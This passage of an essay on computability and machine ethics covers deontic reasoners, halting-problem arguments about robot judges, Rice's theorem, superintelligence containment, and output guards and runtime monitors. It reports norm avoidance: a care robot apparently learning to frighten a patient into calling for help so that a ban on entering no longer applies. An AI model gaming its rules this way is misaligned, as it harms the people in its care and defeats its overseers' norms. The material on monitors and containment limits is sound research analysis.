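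This task can still be hard if the rule refers to things outside the description. Some of the harm tests in the section on rules were hard to compute because they depended on what would have happened otherwise. Rules about time can be hard for the same reason. A program can quickly check from the log whether a robot kept its promises last night, but checking whether the robot's program would keep them on every possible night is PSPACE-complete when the promises are written in linear temporal logic.

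The task of deriving obligations, in which the machine knows the facts of a case and must work out its duties, lies between these two. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, points out that most earlier work only checked whether one particular duty follows. An agent in a new situation would then have to guess which duties to check, and could miss an important one. Steen's method produces the whole list through a series of propositional queries. It needs one query per norm if duties never trigger further duties, and up to about *n*² for *n* norms if they do. If the norms conflict, it may need about 2ⁿ.

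Stenseke reports that checking is far easier than testing validity in modal logic, but he leaves this difference out of his general conclusion about intractability. He also suggests that even the simple question of whether some available action violates no obligation may be intractable in the worst case, because it ranges over relations between facts and actions. That worry is reasonable if the question is about all possible relations, but a machine with 50 available actions and 200 rules can test each action against each rule in 10,000 checks.

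### A care robot with five norms

Suppose a robot looks after Frank, the elderly man who wouldn't exercise, and has these norms:

1. If a dose of medicine is due, offer it.
2. If Frank has refused a dose, record the refusal.
3. If you have a duty to record a refusal, tell the nurse.
4. If Frank has asked for privacy, stay out of his bedroom.
5. If Frank is calling for help, answer him.

As an exception to norm 4, the robot may enter if Frank is calling for help. No dose is due tonight, but Frank refused one earlier. He has asked for privacy and is now calling for help.

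A truth table is one way to find the robot's duties. There are four statements about Frank and five about what the robot must do, so the table has 2⁹ = 512 rows, one for each way of making these statements true or false. The facts rule out all but 32 rows, and the norms rule out all but 4 of those. The duties to record the refusal, tell the nurse and answer Frank hold in all four remaining rows, so they follow. The duty to stay out holds in only two of them, so it doesn't follow.

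Every extra statement doubles the table. If the robot also keeps track of eleven other things, such as whether the television is on, there are 20 statements and 1,048,576 rows. That is still only a millisecond's work for a fast machine, but the table grows as quickly as the number of possible salads did. (Modern programs for propositional logic skip most of the rows, though nobody can guarantee that they will always be fast.)

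Forward chaining is much more direct. The robot goes through its norms, applies those whose conditions hold, and repeats until nothing changes. On the first pass it checks all five norms and the exception. It applies norms 2 and 5, and the exception blocks norm 4. On the second pass it checks norms 1 and 3, and norm 3 now applies because the robot has a duty to record the refusal. On the third pass it checks norm 1 again, finds nothing new and stops. These nine checks give the same three duties as the truth table. Adding statements that no norm mentions doesn't increase the number of checks. With *n* norms, this method needs at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 norm checks, or about half a million for a thousand norms, plus any checks of exceptions.

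Forward chaining can miss duties that a truth table would find. Suppose the robot has one norm to tell the nurse if Frank has fallen, and another to tell her if he has fainted. It detects him on the floor and can infer that he has either fallen or fainted, but not which. He needs the nurse either way, but forward chaining applies neither norm because neither condition is certain. The designer can fix this by adding a norm for finding Frank on the floor. Using a logic that requires less computation therefore leaves some of the reasoning to whoever writes the rules, and they may overlook a case.

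### Reasoners in use

Steen built his method into a program called *rio* and tried it on a legal dispute. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a ruling of the European Court of Justice about bond purchases by the European Central Bank. Steen represented the dispute as seven statements of fact and nine norms. When *rio* ignored conflicts between norms, it derived a contradiction. When it searched for the largest compatible sets of norms, it found three, one matching the European court's view and two matching the German court's. All three imply that the German court must follow the ruling if the ruling is methodically sound, so in this analysis the courts disagreed about whether it was sound. Nine norms have only 512 subsets, so the exponential worst case didn't matter.

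Other researchers deliberately use undecidable logics. The computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and his colleagues developed LogiKEy, a framework that translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as individuals. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), this makes it much easier to make small changes to a deontic logic and see their effects. Provers for higher-order logic may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, but that is acceptable for someone designing a set of rules at a desk. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) gives evidence that a minimal form of translation suits some reasoning tasks better than fuller ones, and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends the work to quantifiers. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes the use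 of LogiKEy in teaching.

Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic that combines quantifiers with operators for mental states and duties. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) applies it to the principle of double effect. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler argue in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) that such logics need new methods of automatic proof, because modeling ethics has different requirements from the usual applications of modal logic.

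Some timings from this group show how much the extra expressive power can slow down proofs. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) describes a guest at a dinner party who works out that his drink is an aperitif. A program found the first-order proofs in about 0.1 milliseconds, but took about 0.9 seconds, or 9,000 times as long, to prove statements such as "Robert believes that his host believes that Robert believes his host is wealthy". These examples are too small to show much about how the time grows with more facts and rules. A delay of 0.9 seconds could be fatal in a car, but would hardly matter to a care robot deciding whether to tell the nurse.

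Speed also matters when a machine must consult the logic repeatedly during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) trained agents that learn by trial and error under a "normative supervisor". The supervisor translates the agent's situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a prover derives what follows, and the agent is punished if it has broken a norm. The method worked whatever the size of the punishment. A million calls to a prover would add more than ten days to training if each took 0.9 seconds, but less than two minutes if each took 0.1 milliseconds.

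Even STIT can be practical if the machine only has to check particular cases. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a STIT logic for agents whose actions have uncertain results. Its method finds an agent's obligations by checking formulas against a given model of the agent's environment, so it doesn't need to test whether they hold in every possible environment. The method does not yet handle conflicting norms.

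*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on Neufeld's work. In Alcaraz's approach, several advisers, who might represent the user, the law and the manufacturer, argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a program weighs their arguments. Writing the arguments by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

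He also identified a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms instead of following them. One way to do this is to create circumstances where a norm no longer applies. If Frank's robot received a reward for tidying his bedroom, it might learn to frighten him into calling for help, because a call for help lifts the ban on entering. The supervisor would correctly conclude that the robot was allowed in, and a faster or more expressive logic would give the same result with the same norms. Alcaraz proposed several ways to train agents out of this behaviour and tested them in simulations. A designer who anticipated the problem could also add a norm against frightening Frank.

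## Moral choices that contain a halting problem

An undecidable logic is a problem for a robot only if the robot must decide every formula. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, looked for undecidability in the moral choice itself. They described a situation in which one of two actions is plainly right and all the facts are available, yet no program can pick the right action in every version. Their argument relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which can be proved in a few lines.

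### Why no program can always predict halting

Suppose a program called Checker takes the text of any program and an input, and always determines correctly whether that program would stop on that input or run forever. The input can be the text of a program, even of the program being checked, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code.

1. Use Checker to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and asks Checker whether that program would stop if it read its own text.
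2. If Checker answers "it stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker answers "it runs for ever", Contrary stops.
3. Give Contrary its own text. It now does the opposite of whatever Checker predicts.

Checker is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Any attempt to write one will sometimes predict that a program stops when it runs forever, predict that it runs forever when it stops, or fail to answer. It must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers in a table, and the repaired program would be the impossible Checker.

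Contrary defeats only the checker inside it. Another program may predict Contrary's behaviour correctly, but a new version of Contrary can be built to defeat that program too.

### The robot and the engineer

Englert and colleagues build up to their main case with four versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a trolley is heading for some children and you can divert it only towards a group of workmen, so neither choice is simply right.

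In the second version, the trolley is heading for an abandoned track, where it will slow down harmlessly. A notorious villainess is standing at the switch, ready to send it towards the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. But she is just deciding to give up evil, so the shot would injure her needlessly. In the third version, she pulls the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move, so the shot would again be needless. You have no way of knowing this in either case. Both cases are like that of the doctor who doesn't know about the patient's allergy, and a human would do no better than a robot.

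In the fourth version, the railway replaces the rusty switch with an automatic one, and the villainess is the engineer who wrote its software. She says she has reformed and hands over the complete code. The software might still send a trolley towards the workmen on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals, so a robot has to hold her while it checks. The robot must eventually release her and let her install the software if it can never cause this harm, and must keep her in custody otherwise. The robot has all the facts, and the outcome doesn't depend on chance or free will.

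She also promises that her software runs in linear time, meaning that it processes any signal of length *n* in at most *cn* + *c* steps, for some fixed number *c*. This rules out endless loops, but Englert and colleagues prove that the robot's problem is still undecidable (Proposition 10). The input to the problem is a linear-time program, the number *c*, and one marked instruction, here the one that sends a trolley at the workmen. The question is whether any signal makes the program carry out that instruction.

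To prove this, take any program B and any input *y*. The engineer can write switch software that responds to a signal of length *n* by simulating the first *n* steps of B on *y*. If B stops within those steps, the software carries out the marked instruction. Otherwise it sets the switch safely. Simulating *n* steps takes time proportional to *n*, so she keeps her promise. Some signal causes harm if and only if B stops on *y*. A robot that could classify all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem.

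For example, if B stops after 5,000 steps, every signal of fewer than 5,000 digits is harmless and every longer one is deadly. A robot that tests longer and longer signals will eventually discover this. If B never stops, the robot will keep testing forever, and an innocent engineer will stay in custody.

The robot can easily find out what any one signal does by running the software on it. The problem is undecidable only because signals can have any length. If the switch accepted only signals of 40 binary digits, a machine that tested a million a second would get through all of them, about 1.1 trillion, in about 13 days. A real controller also has limited memory, so it has finitely many internal states, and an algorithm could in principle check them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible states. For real devices, the obstacle is a shortage of time, and Proposition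 10 doesn't show how serious that shortage is.

Englert and colleagues also describe a military version. In it, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving cars, and drones land on suspicious convoys to inspect the autopilots. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious.

### One program or infinitely many

Any single engineer's case is trivially decidable, as is the question of whether to lie to the murderer, even if nobody can tell which verdict is correct. People have also found real methods for deciding whether the programs on some very long lists halt.

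The best examples come from Turing machines, simple model computers that have a few internal states and write symbols on an endless tape. There are about 63 trillion possible machines with five states and two symbols. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) established that the longest any of them runs on a blank tape before stopping is 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can therefore settle the halting problem for all of them on a blank tape, because a machine still running after that many steps will never stop.

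There are about 232 million billion six-state machines. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had settled all but 1,094 of them by August 2026. One of the rest is Antihydra. Its behaviour is equivalent to updating a number that starts at 4 and a counter that starts at 0. In each round, the machine halves the number, rounding down, triples the result, and adds 2 if the number was even before halving or 3 if it was odd. The sequence begins 4, 8, 14, 23, 36. The machine also adds 2 to the counter if the round's starting number was even and subtracts 1 if it was odd. It stops if it ever has to subtract 1 when the counter is at 0.

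Nobody knows whether the counter ever runs out. If even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, it would rise by half a point per round on average. Once it had reached 100, its chance of ever running out would be about one in a billion trillion. But the numbers follow a fixed rule, so this estimate doesn't prove that the counter never runs out. If the engineer's software did harm only if Antihydra stopped, there would be a right decision about her, but no person or machine could currently prove which decision it was.

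Such cases can be settled. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists a 744-state machine, built in 2016, that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, which the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified as correct, so the machine never halts.

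Other single cases may be impossible to settle by ordinary proof. Adam Yedidia built a machine with 7,918 states. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that nobody can settle its behaviour from the usual axioms of set theory, given reasonable assumptions about their consistency. BusyBeaverWiki now lists a machine with 215 states that stops only if those axioms contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, this machine runs for ever, but nobody can prove that from the axioms, because Kurt Gödel showed that their consistency can't be proved from them. A robot that demanded such a proof would never release an engineer whose software contained this machine, but one that shared most mathematicians' confidence in the axioms would release her, probably rightly.

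Englert and colleagues worry that a government could excuse a killing by an autonomous weapon as a mathematically unavoidable error. This would be a bad excuse, because their theorem shows that every program makes some errors or leaves some cases undecided, not that a particular error was unavoidable.

### What else the robot could do

Englert and colleagues define moral conduct as never misclassifying anyone, so the robot has to release every engineer whose software is safe, however long it takes, and none whose software is harmful. A small change to this definition makes the task computable if the robot presumes innocence, though not if it presumes guilt. The robot can leave each engineer at liberty while it tests longer and longer signals, and arrest her if it finds a harmful one. It then never arrests an innocent engineer and eventually arrests every guilty one.

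A trolley might kill somebody before the robot found the harmful signal. To prevent this, the robot could first test each incoming signal on a copy of the software and block any that made the copy do harm. The delay would be short because the software is guaranteed to run in linear time, the same guarantee that makes the theorem so striking.

The case also ties the engineer's freedom to the use of her software. A robot could let her go and refuse to install it. The railway would then turn down some safe software, which is a real loss but much smaller than a death or a lifetime in custody. It could also ask her for a proof that the software is safe. A machine can check a finished proof quickly, even though no method always finds one. Englert and colleagues recommend this themselves. They want producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer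 can check. (Rice's theorem, a generalization of the halting result, applies to nearly any question about what programs compute, so proofs of this kind matter well beyond railways.)

If the robot has to decide without a proof, it can act on probabilities. An international competition for software that predicts halting uses its scoring to discourage guessing. A correct "it stops" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" scores 0, so a program should answer "it stops" only if it is more than 94% sure. A robot guard could use a similar threshold, set by the harm that each kind of mistake would do. The robot would sometimes be wrong, and whether it had then acted wrongly would depend on whether rightness is determined by the facts or by the evidence available.

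Englert and colleagues concede that theirs is a worst-case result and that failures might be rare and contrived. They add that even "most" programs is hard to define, since there are infinitely many and the proportions depend on how one writes them down. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) illustrate the difficulty in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. They proved that a quick method solves the halting problem for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end, but it succeeds because almost all randomly chosen machines run off that end before doing anything interesting. The argument fails for machines whose tape is infinite in both directions. *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014) reports Alexander Rybalov's result that the halting problem is undecidable again if the share of programs a method leaves out has to shrink exponentially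 as programs get bigger.

Evidence about programs that people write is more useful. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 programs from the competition. They collected twenty answers from each model on each program, drew ten at random and counted any disagreement among the ten as "unknown". GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored higher than every specialised tool except the winner. GPT-5 gave conflicting answers on only 3% of the programs. But when the models correctly said that a program could run for ever, they gave a valid proof only about 41% of the time.

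These results may overstate how well the robot guard would do, because most programmers aren't trying to hide what their programs do. A villainess would choose the code that is hardest to analyze, so the worst case matters. This is a strong reason to require her to prove that her software is safe instead of leaving the robot to find out.

### A drone that might never finish thinking

Passamonti draws a much broader conclusion from the halting problem, that machines that learn their moral principles from examples cannot reason morally as people do. The main illustration is a military drone whose target is using human shields. The drone has to decide whether to go ahead with the attack, but it can't determine in advance whether its deliberation will reach an answer. If it never does, the drone defaults to the action it had chosen earlier, whereas a human operator would always decide.

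The halting theorem doesn't support this. It rules out a single method that predicts the behaviour of every program, but the drone runs only one program, and its designers can choose one that always stops. A program that picks the best action from a list of *n* stops after *n* look-ups. A trained neural network that gives a verdict directly stops after a fixed number of operations, so applying learned principles this way wouldn't lead to endless deliberation. Passamonti would have to show that moral reasoning needs the full generality of programming, so that any program capable of it might run for ever on some dilemma.

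Passamonti also says that an algorithm will loop forever on an undecidable problem, but the algorithm's designers can make it report "unknown" instead.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever stop, but running a program for ten seconds shows whether it stops within that time. Passamonti's drone has to answer "within the required time constraints", so the halting problem doesn't arise for it. The drone may still lack the time to find a good answer, but that is a problem of intractability, and undecidability is not evidence for it.

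A question about halting can be intractable, but only after a limit has made it decidable. Deciding whether a program stops within *t* steps is EXPTIME-complete if *t* is written in ordinary digits. Each extra digit allows ten times as many steps, and no method is fast in every case. But a drone with ten seconds and a processor that performs a billion steps a second can simply run the program, because *t* is only 10 billion.

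The drone's designers decide what it does when its time runs out. Passamonti's example is alarming because the default is to carry on with the earlier plan. The designers could instead make the drone call off the attack or follow the best option it has found so far. None of these defaults is always right, since calling off an attack can also lead to deaths, but the designers can choose one without solving the halting problem.

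### Whether human judges escape

Englert and colleagues make no claim about a human guard who checks the engineer's code by hand. Passamonti claims that a human operator always decides, but the theorem is about always deciding correctly, which the robot failed to do. Always deciding is a lower standard, and a drone that tossed a coin would also meet it.

People don't do that at present. An older example than the unsettled six-state machines is one James Randels described in 1965, which would stop only if Fermat's Last Theorem was false. Until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it, no human guard could have known whether software that did harm if this machine stopped was safe.

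Humans will only ever give finitely many verdicts, so some program would reproduce them all. To find a difference in principle between people and machines, we have to imagine a guard with unlimited time, paper and patience. There is a short argument that the limit applies even to her.

1. A computer with enough time and memory could simulate everything in her brain that affects her verdicts.
2. Some program would therefore give the same verdicts as she does.
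3. No program gives the right verdict on all switch software.
4. Therefore she doesn't either.

Random events in her brain wouldn't help her. Suppose they gave her a two-thirds chance of being right about each program. A computer that knew the odds of those events could work through the possibilities until those that led to the same verdict made up more than half of the total probability. It would then be right about every program, which is impossible.

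Someone who thinks she escapes the limit must therefore reject the first step and hold that the mind does something no computer can simulate. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this in 1961. Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. Lucas thought a person could see that the statement was true, and concluded that the mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports numerous objections, a common one being that the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and people can't always tell whether a complicated system is.

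Even if Lucas were right and the guard's mind were impossible to simulate, she could still misjudge software. Anyone defending her must argue that she would eventually reach the right verdict on every possible program. The University of St Andrews' *Refuting Lucas* quotes Turing's 1950 reply that people had only asserted, without any sort of proof, that the human intellect has no such limits.

Computers, like people, invent new methods when the old ones fail. Dos Santos and colleagues built a system around Google's Gemini model that found exact rules for eleven of the unsettled six-state machines, which nobody had analysed before, and proved the rules correct. Neither the system nor anyone else has settled whether those machines stop.

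Another argument that people can be made to give wrong answers needs no assumption about the brain. Suppose Anna is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and must say yes or no. Either answer would be wrong, although everyone else can answer correctly once they know what she will say. Similarly, the engineer could write software that looks up the guard's verdict and does harm only if the guard has called it safe. This argument is weaker than the one from simulation because it doesn't show that people would misjudge software that ignores their verdicts.

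Suppose the guard did have a special power to tell whether any ordinary program stops. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) explains that a machine with that power still couldn't decide the halting problem for machines like itself, because Turing's argument applies to them too. If the guard's mind worked like such a machine, she could classify every piece of switch software correctly. But if the engineer had the same power, the guard would have no method that could always determine whether the engineer herself would ever do harm.

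## Deciding whether a program is ethical

The problems so far have involved a person or a machine choosing an act. An examiner has to judge a program before it runs, so she has to consider everything it might ever do. A hospital that buys care robots needs an examiner, and the robot that detained the engineer was acting as one. It had to answer a narrow question, whether the engineer's software would ever carry out a marked instruction. That question is undecidable, and the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable for the same reason.

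### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is a property of behaviour if any two programs that behave alike either both have it or both lack it. "Never sends a patient's records to a stranger" is such a property, but "has fewer than a thousand lines" is not, because a long program and a short one can behave identically.

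Rice's theorem is about the results that programs return, so it doesn't capture what is wrong with a program that does something terrible and then runs forever without returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. The proof is almost the same and uses a silent program, which never does anything visible.

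1. Suppose an algorithm called Inspector always determines correctly whether a program is ethical. Suppose also that the silent program is ethical, and pick any unethical program, Rogue.
2. Take any program B and any input *y*. Write a new program that first runs B on *y* without doing anything visible and then, if B stops, behaves exactly like Rogue.
3. If B never stops, the new program behaves like the silent one, so it is ethical. If B stops, the new program behaves like Rogue, so it is unethical.
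4. Inspector's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether B stops on *y*. No algorithm can do that for every B and *y*, so Inspector can't exist.

The silent program may itself be unethical, for example if it controls a care robot, which would then ignore every call for help. In that case the same proof works with an ethical program in place of Rogue. The theorem's only assumption about ethics is that some behaviour is ethical and some isn't.

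A record of actions doesn't include how long they took, and the new program might run for a million years before it started behaving like Rogue. An examiner can decide whether a program does harm in its first billion steps on a given input by running it for that many steps. Amer and colleagues point out that doing harm within a set number of steps isn't a property of behaviour in their sense, because a fast program and a slow one can perform the same actions.

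Motives also matter in some moral theories. Kant describes a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because honesty is good for business. One program could give the right change because it has a rule against cheating, and another because it has calculated that cheating would lose customers. If only the first is ethical, then being ethical isn't a property of a program's behaviour, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. The question can still be undecidable, though, because checking whether a program ever runs its profit-calculating code can also amount to a halting problem.

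### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this kind of argument to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a perfect containment procedure, which lets a program run on an input if and only if this won't harm anyone. To show that no such procedure exists, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then harms people. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I.

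The Max Planck Society announced the result to the public under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out only a procedure that stops every harmful program and also lets every harmless one run. A procedure that blocked every program would still contain the harmful ones.

The next month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

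This is correct but incomplete, because HaltHarm is also a particular program. It is only two lines long, but no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm, because the input can be any program. The containment result therefore depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' stated assumption that a superintelligent machine can run any program and has at least one way of harming people.

CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that can't run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved don't require this ability. But many AI agents write programs in general-purpose languages and run them, so engineers often build in the ability that the theorem assumes. Engineers can still restrict which programs an agent runs and for how long.

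Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions will help. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software is correct, works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, and they think a machine meant to tackle epidemics or poverty can't be restricted that much. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from their theorem. They also accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. CSER concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

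### Four ways round the theorem

Rice's theorem implies that any method for judging arbitrary programs will, for some programs, accept a harmful one, reject a harmless one or fail to reach a verdict. Since accepting a harmful program is usually the worst of these failures, most practical methods reject some harmless ones instead.

| Method | What the examiner accepts | Harmless programs she turns away |
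|---|---|---|
| Demand a proof | Programs that come with a correct proof that they are harmless | Those that nobody has proved harmless |
| Use verified parts | Programs assembled in approved ways from approved parts | Those that contain anything else |
| Limit the running time | Programs that do no harm before a fixed cut-off, when the machine stops them | Those that need longer to finish |
| Allow "unknown" | Programs that an imperfect test can clear | Those on which the test gives up |

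However clever the method, it rejects infinitely many harmless programs, for the same reason that every halting checker fails on infinitely many inputs.

If the examiner demands a proof that a program is safe, as the robot did of the engineer, the supplier has to find the proof and the examiner only has to check each step. But suppose a program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and does harm if it finds one. This program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, there is no counterexample below 4 billion billion, but the conjecture was still open in November 2026. An examiner who demands a proof therefore has to reject the program, although most mathematicians are very confident that it is harmless.

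The same paper gives a recipe for turning any reliable proof checker into a harmless program for which the checker will never accept a proof of harmlessness. The program searches for such a proof and does harm if it finds one. If one existed, the checker would have approved a harmful program, which a reliable checker never does. The program therefore searches forever and does no harm. Such programs can be fairly short. For four simple checkers of between 64 and 409 characters, the recipe added about 940 characters each time. Anyone who trusts the checker can see that the program is harmless and could build a second checker that accepts it, but the recipe works on the second checker too.

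A system built from verified parts also needs a proof about how those parts combine. For example, if a care robot has two medicine dispensers that each obey the maximum daily dose, together they could give Frank twice that dose.

Limiting a program's running time is common. Ethereum, a network on which anyone can run a program, charges for every step and stops a program when its payment runs out. A time limit changes the question from whether a program would ever do harm to whether it does harm before the cut-off.

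The hospital must still decide what to do with a program when the answer is "unknown". Rejecting all such programs would exclude some harmless ones, while accepting them all would sooner or later let in a harmful one. The Linux operating system takes the first approach with small programs that users want to add to its core. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe.

It is hard to say how many useful programs such methods reject. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* reports a test on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions on a simple model computer. Methods that never give a wrong verdict certified 98.2% of them as obeying a ban on one operation. For a ban on leaking a secret, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known. We can infer little about a care robot's software from programs this small.

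The number may not matter much. The same paper proves that a gatekeeper can meet its obligations if there is a decidable set that contains every program it must accept and no program it must refuse. A hospital needs one good program for its robots and has no obligation to accept every harmless one. If a supplier can write that good program in a form that is easy to verify, rejecting the others harms no patients.

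### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building AI systems from verified parts and making sure the systems always stop. Their judge function *J*(*i*, *o*) returns "true" if *o* is an acceptable output for the input *i*. By Rice's theorem, it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program always satisfies *J*. But an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, an examiner can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply *J* to every output.

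Melo and colleagues call this "decidable, though intractable". A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures, too many to check one by one. Melo and colleagues suggest checking whole regions of inputs on which the network behaves linearly, but there can be an enormous number of regions too.

They also claim that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable, but this is true only if the guarantee limits the number of steps to a fixed maximum. A program that always stops within, say, a billion steps can read only a limited amount of input, so there are finitely many cases to check. The engineer's software stopped quickly on every signal, but signals could be of any length, so no algorithm could tell whether any of them was deadly.

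A fixed limit on the number of steps can still be far too high to be practical. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, in contrast to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but 2⁸⁰ steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

Even checking a single input can take as long as running the program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves this with a program that, like Contrary, does the opposite of whatever its checker predicts. Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to respond is therefore wrong. A checker that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs, allowing for the overhead of running one program inside another. In a simulation with eight time limits, each of eight checkers was tested on a program designed to fool it. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were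 always wrong.

So a guarantee of halting makes checking decidable only if it comes with a fixed limit, and even then checking may be infeasible. Melo and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, checking each output as it appears. The system runs *J* on the output and, if *J* rejects it, substitutes a standard output that *J* accepts. This takes one check per output instead of 2ᴸ checks in advance. It works if *J* is fast and there is always an acceptable standard output. A polite refusal will often do for a chatbot, but a care robot might have no acceptable standard output, because doing nothing is wrong when Frank is calling for help, and the right response depends on why he is calling.

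An agent that uses such a model repeatedly may never stop, even if the model itself always does. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that ends the whole process after a fixed number of rounds. They also suggest reward functions in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is more reliable because the penalty works only if the agent successfully pursues its reward and can avoid the penalty by stopping.

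### Checking outputs and actions

Amer and colleagues ask when a program can perfectly filter a language model's outputs. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that reads the prompt and the output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if the model can produce every finite string of symbols, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

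An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard. Given any string, we can search through prompts and random choices until the model produces it, then run the guard on that prompt and string. Because the guard is exact, its output shows whether the string is forbidden, so the policy is decidable.

An algorithm can always tell whether an output violates a ban on a list of phrases, but no algorithm can do this for a ban on all false statements of arithmetic or on programs that would do harm when run. Such policies are undecidable, and any algorithm that blocks every output they forbid also blocks infinitely many that they permit.

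The theorem assumes that every string is a possible output, which isn't true of a model with a maximum output length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so a table marking each one as allowed or forbidden would be an exact guard. With 100 characters to choose from and at most 1,000 characters per output, the table would have more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries, so the obstacle would again be size.

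Their second theorem is about monitors. A monitor sees each action of a running program just before it happens and can stop the program. The policy is now a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence is forbidden. Deciding this is easy if the policy is a list of forbidden actions, because the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list.

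A monitor can therefore prevent every forbidden action without stopping any program that would not have taken one, which no examiner can do by reading the code. Adding a monitor also makes it possible to accept harmless programs that an examiner would otherwise have to reject. For example, someone can attach a monitor to the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture and submit the two together. The combination is provably harmless, and if the conjecture is true, it does exactly what the original would have done.

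This assumes that the monitor sees every action, can stop it in time and can recognise what is forbidden. A monitor can recognise a breach of a four-tablet daily limit by counting tablets. It can't reliably recognise a breach of a ban on sending harmful programs to other machines, because it would have to decide what each program will do, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this for all programs. A monitor that can only stop actions also can't enforce a duty to act, such as the robot's duty to answer Frank.

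### What finite evidence can establish

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* is about what an examiner can establish with unlimited time. Its title refers to checkable rulebooks, in which every verdict comes with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A class of programs has a complete checkable rulebook if and only if membership is semi-decidable, because a machine can try every possible certificate in turn. The paper applies this result to three rules.

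| Rule | Are violations semi-decidable? | Is compliance semi-decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a certain forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same things whichever of two secrets you hold | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program breaks the first rule, running it will eventually reveal the violation. Confidentiality is harder to check. If a program has published five messages when holding one secret and four when holding the other, it may have leaked something, or the second run may just be slower. The duty to answer is equally hard to check, since a request that has waited a year may get an answer tomorrow, and a program that has answered a million requests may not answer the next one.

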